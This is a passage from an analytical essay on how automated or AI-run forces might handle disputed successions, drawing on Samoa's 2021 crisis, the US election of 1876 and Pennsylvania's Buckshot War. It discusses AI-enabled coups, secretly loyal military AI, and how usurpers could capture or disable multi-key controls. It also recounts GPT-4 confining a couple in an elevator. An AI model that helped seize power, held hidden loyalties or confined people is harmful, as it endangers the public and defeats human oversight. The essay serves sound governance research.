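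Chernykh and Svolik (2015), in *Third-party actors and the success of democracy*, use a mathematical model to examine electoral commissions, courts and observers. They find that these third parties help most in close elections, when fear of a confrontation is not enough to make both sides accept the result. The third parties do not have to be impartial, and a moderate bias towards the government can make them acceptable to both sides.

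In Chernykh and Svolik's model, governments accept such institutions when they fear that a narrow victory could lead to a damaging confrontation. An automated force would make that confrontation much less damaging for the government that commanded it. Chernykh and Svolik did not consider such a force, but their reasoning implies that a government that had one would be less willing to create an honest commission or an independent court. A fixed rule would then depend on worse institutions, because it would have removed part of the government's reason to build good ones.

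### Which bargains are worth keeping possible?

The Electoral Commission Act is the easiest of these bargains to defend. Both parties agreed in a public vote on a way to decide before either knew whom it would favour. The Commission's partisan split disappointed almost everyone, but Democrats could not say that Republicans had imposed the Commission on them.

A drafter could make room for such agreements by adding a fifth line to the sample rule, as an exception to line 4:

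5. If both houses of the legislature agree before noon on another way to decide the succession, and most members of each rival party vote for it, follow that instead.

This line requires the consent of parties rather than claimants, because Hayes opposed the Act at first and Tilden had little enthusiasm for it. But it would be useful only while both sides were unsure who would win. Once a certificate named a winner, the winner's party could block any agreement by voting against it. A later trigger would leave more time for talks, but also more time for somebody to tamper with the trigger.

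A settlement like Kenya's is harder to leave room for, since it came after the electoral commission had declared a winner. Kibaki agreed to share power only when the country had become very difficult to govern. To keep such a settlement possible, a drafter must deny the declared winner complete control of an obedient force while the result is in serious doubt. The drawback is that this limit would also apply to an honest winner whose opponent had manufactured the doubt. Kenya's accord seems worth that drawback, given how many people had died and how little anyone could learn from the count.

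The 1877 talks at Wormley's Hotel seem much less worth protecting. They probably made little difference to who became president, and the people most affected had no part in them. Making the machines reject any settlement that takes away somebody's rights would not have blocked such a deal, because its text would have promised local self-government and respect for the rights of all citizens. The harm came from what one side did after the other had lost the means to object. A rule that kept federal protection in place until Black Southerners could vote safely would have been better, although somebody would still have had to judge when they could.

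Mehler and Tull's proposal to exclude those who prey on civilians would also be hard to apply. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court later charged politicians from both camps over Kenya's violence, and those cases collapsed. A strict test in January 2008 might have excluded some of the people whose followers the accord needed to restrain, based on evidence nobody had yet examined.

A drafter also cannot simply allow negotiations when the ambiguity is real and forbid them when it is manufactured. From outside, both kinds of succession begin with a declared winner, a loser who alleges fraud, and crowds in the streets. In Kenya, Kriegler's inquiry took six months to conclude that nobody could know who had won, and it reported in September 2008, about seven months after the rivals had agreed to share power.

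## Could software or an AI judge decide the unclear case?

Software could have checked the arithmetic of Kenya's returns in hours, and AI systems can now read statutes and court rulings. A designer who doubts that a short rule can cover every case might therefore let a machine work out who lawfully holds the office once a dispute has begun. The machine could run ordinary code that applies a formula written in advance, or it could interpret the law itself, as a judge does.

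### Five women or six

Even a numerical rule, the kind ordinary code handles best, can have more than one meaning. In Samoa in 2021, a rule about a single percentage could be read in two ways, and control of the government was at stake.

Samoa amended its constitution in 2013 so that women would make up at least 10 percent of parliament. As the Supreme Court of Samoa's *FAST Party v Electoral Commissioner* (2021) explains, parliament then had 49 seats. Ten percent of 49 is 4.9, so the drafters added that the minimum "for the avoidance of doubt is presently 5". In 2019 parliament grew to 51 seats, but the constitution still gave the number as five, even though five women would be only 9.8 percent of the members.

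A programmer would have had to choose between two standard ways of rounding. For 51 seats, rounding to the nearest whole number gives five women, and rounding up gives six. Both methods give five for any parliament of 45 to 50 seats, so a programmer who tested either one on the parliament of 2013 would have found nothing wrong.

The election of 9 April 2021 gave 25 seats to the Human Rights Protection Party (HRPP), which had governed for about 40 years, and 25 to FAST, a party less than a year old. An independent won the last seat. Five of the winners were women. On the evening of 20 April, the day before the independent was due to choose a side, the electoral commissioner announced on Facebook that an HRPP candidate, Aliimalemanu Alofa Tuuau, would join parliament as its sixth woman. The independent chose FAST, which left the parties tied at 26 each.

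On 17 May three Supreme Court judges unanimously cancelled the appointment. Two held that the minimum number of women was five, because the constitution gave that figure, but Justice Vui Clarence Nelson held that it was six, because five women fell short of 10 percent. On 2 June the Court of Appeal of Samoa, in *Electoral Commissioner v FAST Party* (2021), agreed with Nelson that the minimum was six. It also ruled that nobody could appoint an additional woman until the courts had dealt with every challenge to the results and voters had filled any vacant seats, since more women might win in the meantime. At that point 28 of the 51 results were under challenge.

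| Reading of the clause | FAST–HRPP seats on 24 May, when parliament was due to meet |
|---|---|
| At least five women | 26–25 |
| At least six, with the sixth appointed at once | 26–26 |
| At least six, with the sixth appointed after challenges and by-elections | 26–25 |

The HRPP won the argument about rounding but lost the argument about timing, which mattered more.

It still did not leave office. The head of state had called parliament for 24 May but suspended the call two days before. The Supreme Court sat on a Sunday and ruled the suspension unlawful, but the outgoing Speaker had the chamber locked and the keys brought to his house. FAST's members took their oaths in a marquee outside. Their leader, Fiame Naomi Mata'afa, later gave evidence that Prime Minister Tuilaepa Sailele Malielegaoi was using the Court of Appeal's earlier June ruling to argue that parliament could not meet until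 after the by-elections, and that he would remain as "custodian" until then. On 25 June, in a second ruling, *Electoral Commissioner v FAST Party* (2021), the Court of Appeal of Samoa explained that it had decided neither point.

The Court of Appeal of Samoa ended the dispute on 23 July. In *Attorney General v Latu* (2021), it ruled that the ceremony in the marquee was lawful and that FAST had been the government since 24 May. Tuilaepa conceded a few days later, and Mata'afa became Samoa's first female prime minister. Two months earlier, a clause meant to bring women into parliament had helped her opponents keep her out of office.

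The same clause soon caused another dispute. No woman won a by-election that November, so the commissioner appointed two additional women to reach six. The Supreme Court then held that a third must join them, because a man had won a seat that a woman had vacated. In November 2022 the Court of Appeal of Samoa reversed that decision in *Tuuau v Leota* (2022) because parliament already had six women. Not everyone accepted that six was the right number. In *A critique of the Samoan Court of Appeal's decision*, Asafo (2021) had argued that the judges encroached on parliament's power to make law.

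A force that relied on code would have had its answer on 20 April. If the code rounded to the nearest whole number, FAST would have had a majority once the independent joined. If the code rounded up and made the appointment at once, there would have been a tie. A programmer would have chosen the rounding method years earlier, probably without realizing it was a choice.

### One speed limit and 52 programs

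Programmers make such choices even when the law is simple and nobody's career depends on it. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* describes an experiment in which Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit. A sensor recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program that found violations in the data and issued mock tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit.

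The programmers had the same speeds and the same limits, but they differed over details the law had never needed to specify, because no police officer takes continuous readings. They had to decide whether a driver who speeds for a minute, with the sensor taking a reading every second, commits one offence or 60. They also had to decide whether to allow a few miles per hour of leeway, as officers usually do. Hills pushed the car over the limit even when its cruise control was set exactly to the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes the underlying choice as one between the letter and the intent of the law.

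These programmers had no legal training, but adding lawyers may not fix the problem. Escher, Bilik, Banovic and Green tested this in *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), for which 15 teams turned a bankruptcy statute into software. Six of the teams included legal experts, yet most of the tools gave wrong legal advice and their builders did not notice. A country would surely take more care over its succession rule than volunteers take over an exercise, but care helps only if somebody suspects an error, and the one in Samoa went unnoticed through two rounds of constitutional drafting.

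*When logic lays down the law* (2018) found the same problem in a regulation on tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers drive and rest. Software already enforces this regulation, and where the text is unclear, programmers rather than legislators end up deciding what is legal. The paper discusses making the algorithm itself the official law as one remedy. For a succession rule, this would end any argument about whether the code matched the statute, but every bug would become part of constitutional law, and a claimant who lost because of one would have no higher text to appeal to.

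Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, who designed the speeding experiment, argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that people who automate one part of law enforcement should deliberately preserve human discretion in another. The NORC study of Florida's ballots came close to this division of labour, because nobody used its computer to decide which standard was lawful. Code that applies every standard can show officials within minutes which of their disagreements would change the winner.

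### Three ways for an AI to read an unclear rule

An AI system that interprets rules might avoid some of the coders' trouble, because it can consider a rule's purpose. It still needs a method for cases where a rule is unclear or two rules conflict. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine three methods and find a danger in each.

One method is to train the system to infer what the author of the rule meant. This works well for everyday instructions, but it gives the author too much power, since authors can have intentions that no other reader could find in the text. Samoa had a mild version of this problem. When Prime Minister Tuilaepa introduced the women's clause in 2012, he told parliament that the minimum number of women would rise automatically if the number of members rose. That is good evidence for a minimum of six, and Justice Nelson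 relied on it. But Tuilaepa's party needed the sixth seat in 2021, and the lawyer who argued for that seat in court had been attorney general when the amendment passed. The speech was at least public and nine years old. A system that used evidence of intent from outside the public record would have had to rely on the word of people who were trying to stay in office.

Another method is to have the system predict how a court or an appointed committee would rule, and act on the prediction. Forethought considers this natural for law, since courts interpret law. But if a force always deferred to a committee, the committee could use it to stage a coup. Courts do not have that power today because people would stop obeying a court that made outrageous claims. If a supreme court announced that it would govern the country, the army would probably ignore it, but machines trained to defer to the court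 would obey.

Davidson and his co-authors suggest that the system could instead predict what the committee would decide if its members were in their right minds and acting in good faith, which they admit is less well defined. This approach would have helped in Côte d'Ivoire, because an honest Constitutional Council would not have cancelled so many of Ouattara's votes. It would help much less in a genuinely ambiguous succession, where by definition informed people acting in good faith disagree. The Electoral Commission's answer in 1877 depended on whether the fifth justice was Davis or Bradley, and assuming both men were honest does not show which of them should have had the seat.

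If machines act on a forecast before the judges rule, the judges must then either confirm what has already happened or order an armed force to change sides. In Samoa, a system that in early May correctly predicted the Supreme Court's ruling would have settled on five women, and one that correctly predicted the Court of Appeal's later ruling would have settled on six.

The remaining method is to let the system decide what the text reasonably means. The system then doesn't depend on anyone's hidden intentions, and no committee can capture it. But somebody may find a loophole that the drafters never imagined, and a system that reads the text carefully might accept it. Oregon's E. A. Cronin tried to use something like a loophole when he declared two vacancies and filled one with a man who was waiting outside. Developers could train the system to reject unreasonable loopholes, but parties often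 disagree about whether a reading is a loophole or the plain meaning of the text. Democrats, for example, thought it was an unreasonable trick for Watts to resign as an elector and take the place again minutes later.

### Would anyone have listed the postmaster?

Because none of the three methods is safe, Forethought's firmest recommendation is to look for hard cases in advance. It says developers should spend an "extremely large amount of effort and compute" on finding edge cases, including absurd and unrealistic ones, and test both the rules and the AI systems against them to find principles that fail catastrophically as rarely as possible. The search will miss some cases, but a system that behaves acceptably in thousands of tested cases is more likely to behave acceptably in a new one.

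In Samoa's case, a program that tried every size of parliament from 40 to 60 seats would have found the conflict at 51, and one that varied the date of the appointment would have found the timing problem.

The election of 1876 is a harder test. Someone drafting a succession rule in 1875 might have foreseen a dispute over a village postmaster, because Congress had already come across the problem. In 1837 a committee found several deputy postmasters among the previous year's electors. It reported that the Constitution disqualified them, and that resigning from the post office after becoming an elector did not make them eligible. Martin Van Buren had won by far more than a few votes, so Congress counted the postmasters' votes and did nothing further.

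A systematic search would therefore have found the postmaster by checking each constitutional requirement against each official act. The follow-up questions are harder. If an elector is ineligible, is his place vacant, or does the runner-up take it? May the other electors choose him again once he has left his job? What if the governor certifies the runner-up, and the runner-up keeps the envelope? Twenty such questions with two answers each allow about a million combinations. A committee of Congress could not work through that many, but an AI system could group them and report the few dozen kinds that change the winner.

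But somebody would still have to choose the answers. Congress had the list in 1837 but lacked a reason to act on it. Legislators should ideally settle such a question before anyone knows whom the answer will help, but that is also when it seems least worth their time. An AI-run search could make the danger harder to ignore by showing how a postmaster might decide a presidency. And legislators who disagreed about the right answer might still accept any clear one, as drivers accept a rule about which side of the road to use.

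However, if the rule is public, an opponent with a capable AI system can run the same search for cases the drafters missed, then try to bring one about. The drafters have to find every serious flaw, because the opponent needs only one that it can exploit in time. Searching in advance probably still helps on balance, because most past crises arose from fairly simple gaps, such as a tie or a missing seal. It would be less reliable against planned crises than accidental ones.

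### How well do models read law?

AI systems have become much better at legal tasks. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that in 2022 the grades of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on law school exams never rose above a B, while by the spring of 2025 the company's o3 model was getting some A+ grades. On LegalBench, a widely used legal benchmark, GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5.

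*Judge AI* (2025), by the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, tested how a model rules when the law favours one side and sympathy the other, which exams do not show. It reused an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who gave US federal judges a simulated appeal in a war crimes case and varied whether the precedent favoured the defendant and whether the defendant was sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the defendant's character had a large one, although the judges did not mention it in their written reasons. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of the defendant's character. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting it to behave more like the judges, but none worked.

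In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a simulated dispute whose outcome depended on which state's law applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 federal judges who had decided the same case did so 52 percent of the time.

These advantages matter in a disputed succession. The Electoral Commission split along party lines, and five justices stopped the Florida count partly for lack of time. A model that ignored who would benefit and could read 20,000 pages of testimony overnight would have been useful in both disputes. But the 2026 experiment could score GPT-5 only because the case had a correct answer. Nobody can score a model that way on a genuinely ambiguous succession, where applying rules strictly is also less obviously a virtue. Under a strict reading, Massachusetts would have thrown out Westfield's votes in 1839 because they lacked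 a seal.

Models have been less consistent on unclear rules. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min, Waldon and Schneider asked models whether legal terms covered particular situations and found that changing the format of the question could lead to very different conclusions. Newer models may well be more consistent, but the rival parties in a succession would still fight over the wording of any question put to an AI judge, as they fight over ballots.

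*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studies how to reduce this kind of disagreement. It begins with a conversation in which GPT-4 controlled an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. In response to a rumour of an epidemic lockdown, GPT-4 shut a couple inside for their own safety. When the researchers told it that time had passed, it interpreted the same laws differently and let the couple out, reasoning that keeping them inside would now do more harm.

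Courts limit such swings through appeals, precedent and settled principles of interpretation, but He and colleagues found few equivalents in the way developers train AI systems on written principles. They tested two remedies on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. The first was to revise an ambiguous rule until a panel of models read it more uniformly, and the second was to keep the rule but tell the models how to interpret it. Both made the panel significantly more consistent.

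They measured disagreement by its entropy. If a share p of the panel answers yes and the rest answer no, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the panel splits evenly. The Electoral Commission's votes of eight to seven have an entropy of about 0.997. One added instruction, such as "accept the canvass that state law provides for", might have brought the entropy of a panel of models close to 0. It would also have made Hayes president, while an instruction to look behind the canvass for fraud might have elected Tilden. Consistency is valuable because it prevents arbitrary treatment, but whoever writes the instruction that produces it in effect decides the case.

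Participants in the workshop on law-following AI asked whether such a system should be "a textualist or a purposivist". A textualist follows the ordinary meaning of a law's words, and a purposivist asks what the law was meant to achieve. The choice between them could have decided the election of 1876. A textualist would probably find that a village postmaster holds an "Office of Trust or Profit", so Watts could not be an elector. A purposivist might answer that the ban exists to keep the president's appointees from choosing the next president, and that it would be absurd to overturn Oregon's vote because of such a minor official.

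Choosing textualism would not have settled everything, though. Oregon's list of the ways a vacancy could arise ended with "or otherwise", and a textualist could read that broadly enough to put Watts back. In Samoa, the judges who read the clause as requiring at least five women and those who read it as requiring at least six all said they were following its wording.

### What the developers' own rules provide

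Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including whose instructions the models should follow. Neither Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude nor the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have a specific rule for cases where two people claim the same public office.

Anthropic's constitution comes closer. It directs Claude to refuse to help anyone seize or keep power illegitimately, and it offers three tests of legitimacy. These are whether the person gained power through a process widely recognised as fair, whether the power is subject to checks so that others can later contest or undo it, and whether the person is acting openly. Gbagbo would fail at least the first test. Hayes and Tilden are much harder to separate, since each relied on a process that half the country thought fair and both had supporters who cheated. The second test is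 perhaps the most useful, because it counts against any claimant whose victory nobody could reverse.

The constitution also covers disputes over who controls Claude itself. When the people entitled to instruct Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. If somebody has stolen the model or subverted those processes, Claude should stop helping and become passive. This works for a company whose official processes are fairly easy to identify, but in a contested succession people disagree about which process is official.

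Where the document is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the whole most coherent, given the text and Anthropic's explanations and broader intentions. This combines two of the methods that Davidson and his co-authors describe, following the author's intention and using the system's own judgment. Each method limits the other, though the author's views still carry considerable weight.

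The Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. If two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one normally prevails. This makes sense when a customer changes her mind, but if two presidents had equal rank, the machines would obey whoever gave the latest order, and each president could override the other by issuing a new one. OpenAI wrote the rule for chatbots and software agents rather than armies, and no competent designer would copy it into an army unchanged. But as the tie of 1801 showed, a convention that works in ordinary cases can go unexamined until two people have equal claims.

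### Reasoning well and having the standing to decide

In November 2001 the NORC study of Florida's ballots suggested that Gore would have won a full review. The researchers had far better evidence about the ballots than the U.S. Supreme Court had a year earlier, and they had used it more carefully. But nobody seriously proposed that Bush should leave office as a result. No law had authorised the researchers to choose a president, and neither party had agreed to be bound by their findings.

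Samoa's Court of Appeal was in the opposite position. People could think its ruling wrong and still accept that it had the authority to decide. Its reasoning about the sixth woman was open to serious objections, and two of the three judges in the court below had read the clause differently. But the constitution had established the court before the dispute, both parties had argued before it, and it had explained its reasoning in public. When it named the lawful government, the man who had held on to power for two months gave way.

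An AI judge could reason much better than any court and still lack this standing. Greater accuracy would not provide it, because in a genuinely ambiguous case the losing side can point to a respectable argument that the machine rejected, and would need some reason to accept the machine's choice over its own. O'Keefe and his colleagues list as one advantage of law over morality that law has established procedures for resolving disagreements about what it means. A model that produces an interpretation has not gone through any of those procedures.

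A legislature could try to give an AI system standing by naming it in law as the arbiter. The parties would then have to agree on a model, which they could study in a way that nobody could study Justice Davis. In January 1877 Democrats and Republicans accepted the Electoral Commission partly because neither could be sure how it would vote. With a copy of the model, each party could test the dispute on it a thousand times before deciding whether to consent, and the party that expected to lose would refuse. If the legislature chose the model years before any dispute, the parties could use their copies to learn which kinds of evidence most influenced its decisions and arrange to have that evidence. Keeping the model secret would prevent both kinds of testing, but then nobody outside could check whether its developer had biased it.

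Updating the model would also cause trouble. A model chosen in one year would be out of date by the next election, and whoever approved its replacement might be choosing the next president. People would fight over when to replace the model, as they fought over when judges retired in Bangladesh.

Human judges also face the consequences of their decisions. Breyer worried in 2000 that the ruling would damage the Court's reputation, and Samoa's judges revisited their June judgment because politicians were misusing it. Officials can appeal against a judge's decision, criticise the judge and, as a last resort, refuse to carry out an outrageous order. If an AI judge's verdict goes straight to an automated force, the force may act on it before anyone has read the reasons.

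An AI system without the power to decide could still greatly help the people who have it. In Samoa it could have shown the judges in April that the dispute depended on the appointment date as well as the rounding, which might have saved them one ruling and a clarification. In Florida it could have told both sides that the overvotes mattered more than the dimpled ballots, and Gore's lawyers might then have asked for a different recount.

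## What should the force do while nobody has clearly won?

Officials may need weeks to settle a close succession, with or without an AI system's help, and an automated force has to do something in the meantime. The four-line sample rule makes it obey whomever a single document names. If a commander chose instead, the country would depend on that commander's loyalties. The table sets out five designs that avoid both problems.

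| Design | Rule | Best parallel | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral posture | Protect people and public buildings, and obey neither claimant | Pennsylvania's militia in 1838 | Helps whoever holds the buildings or has armed followers |
| Caretaker | Obey a temporary leader with narrow powers who must leave by a fixed date | Greece's judge-led governments | The caretaker may stay |
| Joint instruction | Follow any settlement that all the main claimants sign or both houses pass | The Electoral Commission Act of 1877 | One holdout can block it |
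| Balanced tribunal | Obey the winner before a panel on which both sides have equal weight | Minnesota's recount of 1962–63 | One member may decide everything |
| Shared command | Use force at home only if several officials approve and no court forbids it | Rhode Island's appeals for federal troops in 1842 | A usurper can use the safeguards to switch the force off |

### A general between two legislatures

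In December 1838 Pennsylvania had two houses of representatives. Mueller (1922), in *The Whig Party in Pennsylvania*, traces this to Philadelphia County, where Democratic election judges left out every vote from the Northern Liberties district to help their candidate for Congress, though the complaint of fraud concerned only one of the district's seven wards. The Whig judges drew up their own returns, which showed Whigs also winning the county's seats in the state legislature.

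The Whig returns were the first to reach Thomas Burrowes, the secretary of the commonwealth. Burrowes also ran the campaign of Governor Joseph Ritner, who had just lost re-election. He urged Ritner's supporters to treat the election "as if we had not been defeated" until somebody investigated it.

The state house had 100 seats, eight of them in dispute. On 4 December the Democrats organised a house of 56 members under William Hopkins. The Whigs and their allies, the Anti-Masons, organised one of 52 under Thomas Cunningham. Each total included that side's eight claimants from Philadelphia. Without them the Democrats had 48 members and their opponents 44, so neither side had the 51 it needed.

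That afternoon a Democratic crowd disrupted the state senate. The senate's speaker escaped through a window with Burrowes and the Anti-Masonic leader Thaddeus Stevens. Ritner, who remained governor until January, called out the militia and asked for federal troops. Captain Edwin Sumner, who commanded the nearest troops, refused because the disturbance seemed "to proceed from political differences alone". According to Econlib's *Buckshot War*, President Martin Van Buren also refused, on the ground that the federal government should not support either party in a contest over organising the house.

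Major General Robert Patterson brought the militia from Philadelphia, armed with buckshot and ball. *The Tired Soldier*, a satirical pamphlet of 1839, reprints his orders. On the way he told his men to avoid political discussion, because "A soldier belongs to no party". On 10 December he barred anyone in uniform or carrying arms from the Capitol, its grounds and the public offices. One company guarded the arsenal, and the rest stayed in their quarters. Patterson also promised "strict subordination to the civil authorities", but did not say which authorities he meant.

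The printed orders do not record what Patterson said to Governor Ritner. According to later accounts, he told Ritner that he would protect public property and let his men defend themselves, but would not put either Speaker in the chair or fire on the crowd. These accounts are consistent with the orders, but they may have been embellished in retelling. h2g2's *Pennsylvania's Buckshot War*, a weaker source, repeats a story that Ritner told Patterson to take his orders from the Speaker of the House. That instruction would have been useless because there were two Speakers.

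The militia left after about a week. On 17 December three of Cunningham's members moved to the Hopkins house, giving it 51 undisputed members. Although the senate had twice as many Whigs as Democrats, it recognised the Hopkins house around Christmas. Many Whigs had come to dislike Burrowes's claim that he could choose between rival returns.

Foley credits Patterson with sparing the state a worse calamity, and that seems fair. An automated force built to obey the sitting governor would probably have cleared the hall for Cunningham, whose party would then have controlled both houses. Patterson's restraint gave a few legislators time to change their minds.

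Patterson's order that his men stay out of the Capitol also helped the Democrats, though, because it left them in possession of the building. Hopkins's members had stayed in session on 4 December after Cunningham's adjourned, then kept the hall under guard and forced their opponents to meet elsewhere. Patterson was a Democrat himself, which may have made the order easier to give.

### Who gains when soldiers stand aside

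A force can do much to decide a disputed succession by leaving, as South Carolina and Louisiana show. After the elections of 1876, each state had two governors and two legislatures.

In South Carolina, the Republican Daniel Chamberlain took the oath as governor on 7 December 1876, and the Democrat Wade Hampton took it a week later. Federal soldiers had been guarding the doors of the State House since 28 November. That day, Democrats from Edgefield and Laurens could not get in because the Republican board had thrown out their counties' votes. Guarding the doors had forced the army to take a position on who had been elected.

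Hampton did not need the State House. He asked his supporters to pay him a tenth of the previous year's taxes, and many did, while Chamberlain could collect very little. White rifle clubs also supported Hampton. President Hayes withdrew the soldiers from the State House on 10 April 1877, and Chamberlain gave up his office the next day.

In Louisiana, the Republican Stephen Packard and the Democrat Francis Nicholls both took the oath as governor on 8 January 1877. The next day, several thousand armed supporters of Nicholls took over the state courts and police stations in New Orleans, leaving Packard with little more than the State House. President Grant told the army to keep the peace without recognising either government for the time being, which preserved the division of control that the takeover had created. The troops left on 24 April, and Packard's government collapsed within days.

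A neutral force still has to decide what to do. If it withdraws, the side with more armed followers gains an advantage. If it guards each building for its present occupant, it rewards whoever moved in first, and a claimant who knows this will seize the police stations beforehand. The force could also keep the buildings open to both sides. In South Carolina, the two rival houses shared one chamber for four days, each with its own Speaker, but they could not have governed that way for long.

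The most defensible version would keep private armed groups away from everyone, whichever side they supported. It would not have looked neutral in Louisiana in 1877, where nearly all the men it disarmed would have been Democrats. Nicholls would have complained, correctly, that the force was stopping him from taking office. But the alternative was to let rifle clubs choose the governor. A designer has to decide in advance that a claimant may not benefit from private violence, and accept that enforcing this will sometimes hurt one side much more than the other.

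Machines would be better than Patterson's men at holding such a position for months, since they would not get homesick or be swayed by the crowd. They would also need accurate information about who was armed, and reports in a crisis can be badly wrong. During Rhode Island's rebellion of 1842, a federal colonel reported that 2,500 insurgents held a fortified village. *Federal Aid in Domestic Disturbances* (1903), a history of the army's use at home, puts the number there at about 250.

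### A caretaker with a date to leave

A neutral force can hold a position, but it cannot pay pensions or respond to a foreign attack. If the dispute outlasts the old president's term, somebody has to govern, and a caretaker is the obvious choice.

Greece has repeatedly used caretaker governments. If its parties cannot form a government after an election, the president appoints the head of one of the country's highest courts to lead a cabinet until a new vote. In 2012 the judge Panagiotis Pikrammenos served as prime minister for about five weeks, until the next government was ready. But the Greeks agreed on how many seats each party had won, so the caretaker did not have to govern while two people both claimed to have won.

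Bangladesh's caretakers faced that kind of distrust, and one of them stayed for almost two years. A fixed rule could help here. A date is a simple trigger, and overstaying would be very hard if the machines stopped obeying the caretaker after thirty days. But the machines would then need someone else to obey. If the dispute was still unresolved, the country might ask the caretaker to remain, so a caretaker who wanted to stay would have a reason to prolong the dispute.

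Limits on a caretaker's powers are harder to enforce than an end date. A caretaker should not replace election officials, change the succession rule or prosecute a claimant, and a drafter can list those acts, but emergencies are harder to write rules for. If the caretaker may use force to stop riots, an ambitious one will claim riots as a pretext for using it, but a caretaker without that power can't stop a claimant's supporters from burning down the counting office.

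The best protection may be to make the job unattractive. A retired judge who can never hold office again has less to gain from staying than a Speaker whose party hopes to keep the presidency.

### Letting the rivals give the order together

A joint-instruction clause requires much less of the machines. They stay neutral until the claimants sign an agreement, and then do whatever it requires. The designers don't have to predict the terms, which might be a commission, a recount, a new election or a shared cabinet.

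A rule that waits for both sides to sign an agreement would have worked well in January 1877, when both parties supported the Electoral Commission Act. It would have failed in Côte d'Ivoire, where Laurent Gbagbo had lost but could have kept the force from the winner for as long as he refused to sign.

The danger grows with the number of signatures required. If each claimant is 80 percent likely to accept a reasonable deal, and each decides independently, the chance that all accept is 64 percent with two claimants and only 41 percent with four. The word "main" in "all the main claimants" is meant to limit the number, but somebody has to decide who counts as a main claimant. A rich candidate who came a distant third would argue hard to be included.

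If both houses of the legislature must approve a settlement, no individual can veto it. But this rule assumes that everyone knows which body is the lower house, and in Pennsylvania people disagreed about that. If the machines had accepted any measure passed by "both houses", the Whig senate and Cunningham's 52 members could have passed one on 4 December.

A candidate could also be forced to sign a settlement at gunpoint, just as a governor could be forced to sign a certificate. Requiring the claimants to sign in public, in front of judges, and to confirm the agreement three days later would help, although a threat against a family can last longer than three days.

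Joint instruction from the rivals works best as a way out of some other arrangement. How willing they are to use it depends on what happens if they refuse. If refusing leads to a caretaker whom neither side controls, both have some reason to talk.

### A tribunal that neither side controls

Rivals who cannot agree on a winner may still agree on judges. Foley has proposed sending such disputes to a tribunal with an equal number of members from each side and one neutral member acceptable to both.

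His example of how not to do it is a 1985 House task force of two Democrats and one Republican, which had to settle a disputed congressional seat in Indiana. All three members accepted that they should treat similar ballots alike. But at least five of the district's 15 counties had already counted absentee ballots that lacked a required notary's or witness's signature, and officials could no longer separate these from the rest. The task force would either break Indiana law by counting the remaining defective ballots or treat voters unequally by leaving them out.

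The task force also restored about 5,000 polling-place ballots that some counties had rejected because poll workers had failed to initial or number them. Its one Republican, Bill Thomas, objected. Counting the ballots was reasonable, since the voters had done nothing wrong and many of the ballots came from mainly African American precincts. But because Democrats always had a majority on the panel, it could not persuade Republicans of that, and they remained furious for years after the House seated the Democrat.

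Minnesota did better in its 1962 governor's election. Three judges acceptable to both sides oversaw the recount, and in March 1963 they unanimously found that the challenger, Karl Rolvaag, had beaten Governor Elmer Andersen by 91 votes out of more than 1.2 million. Andersen, who had stayed in office until then, left without appealing.

Those judges took over after the dispute had begun, when each side still thought it could win. A tribunal that exists before the election does not depend on such luck. It gives both parties time to reject partisan candidates, and neither can tailor the panel to the facts of the case. A ruling party can still try to control the panel by choosing a "neutral" member who secretly favours it, and it would gain more by succeeding if the machines obeyed whatever the panel decided.

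A balanced tribunal also tends to leave the decision to one person. If the four partisan members split evenly, the fifth chooses the president, as Justice Bradley did. Unlike Bradley, that person would have had both sides' approval beforehand. This is a real improvement, but the losing side could still blame one person for the result.

### Several keys and an off switch

A dishonest caretaker or tribunal is less dangerous if it cannot command the force alone. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments buy such systems from several suppliers. Using several suppliers guards against systems that are secretly loyal to someone at the company that built them. For domestic deployments, a government could go further by requiring several officials to approve an order, letting a court veto it, and giving humans a shut-off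 that the commander does not control.

The number of approvals matters a great deal. Suppose five officials hold keys and a usurper has an independent 20 percent chance of winning over each. The table compares two rules. The last column shows how often the usurper could use captured keys to stop the force from acting against a coup.

| Keys needed to order force | Chance that the usurper can order it | Chance that the usurper can block it |
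|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring all five key-holders to agree makes the force almost impossible to misuse but very easy to paralyse. Requiring three of five balances the two dangers. The calculation makes both rules look better than they are, because it assumes that key-holders decide independently, and officials from the same party do not. If three of them owe their careers to the president, one telephone call may be enough to win over all three.

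Rhode Island's rebellion is an old example of shared approval. In 1842 the state had two governors. Samuel King led the government under a royal charter of 1663, which gave the vote only to landowners and their eldest sons. Thomas Dorr led a rival government that reformers had created under a new constitution. King asked for federal troops in April, and President John Tyler answered that he could act only against "an actual insurrection". When King asked again in June, Tyler pointed out that the state legislature was in session, so the request had to come from the legislature.

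Those conditions kept federal soldiers out of a dispute they would have ended at once. But the delay suited King, since he already had the larger militia. His 2,500 to 3,000 men marched on Dorr's fortified village and found it empty. A new constitution soon gave more people the vote.

Shutting the machines off is similarly biased, because a usurper who cannot win control of them may be content to have them turned off. Forethought observes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If one faction has a few hundred loyal gunmen and the rest of the country relies on machines, an order to switch everything off because the succession is unclear could help that faction more than any other order.

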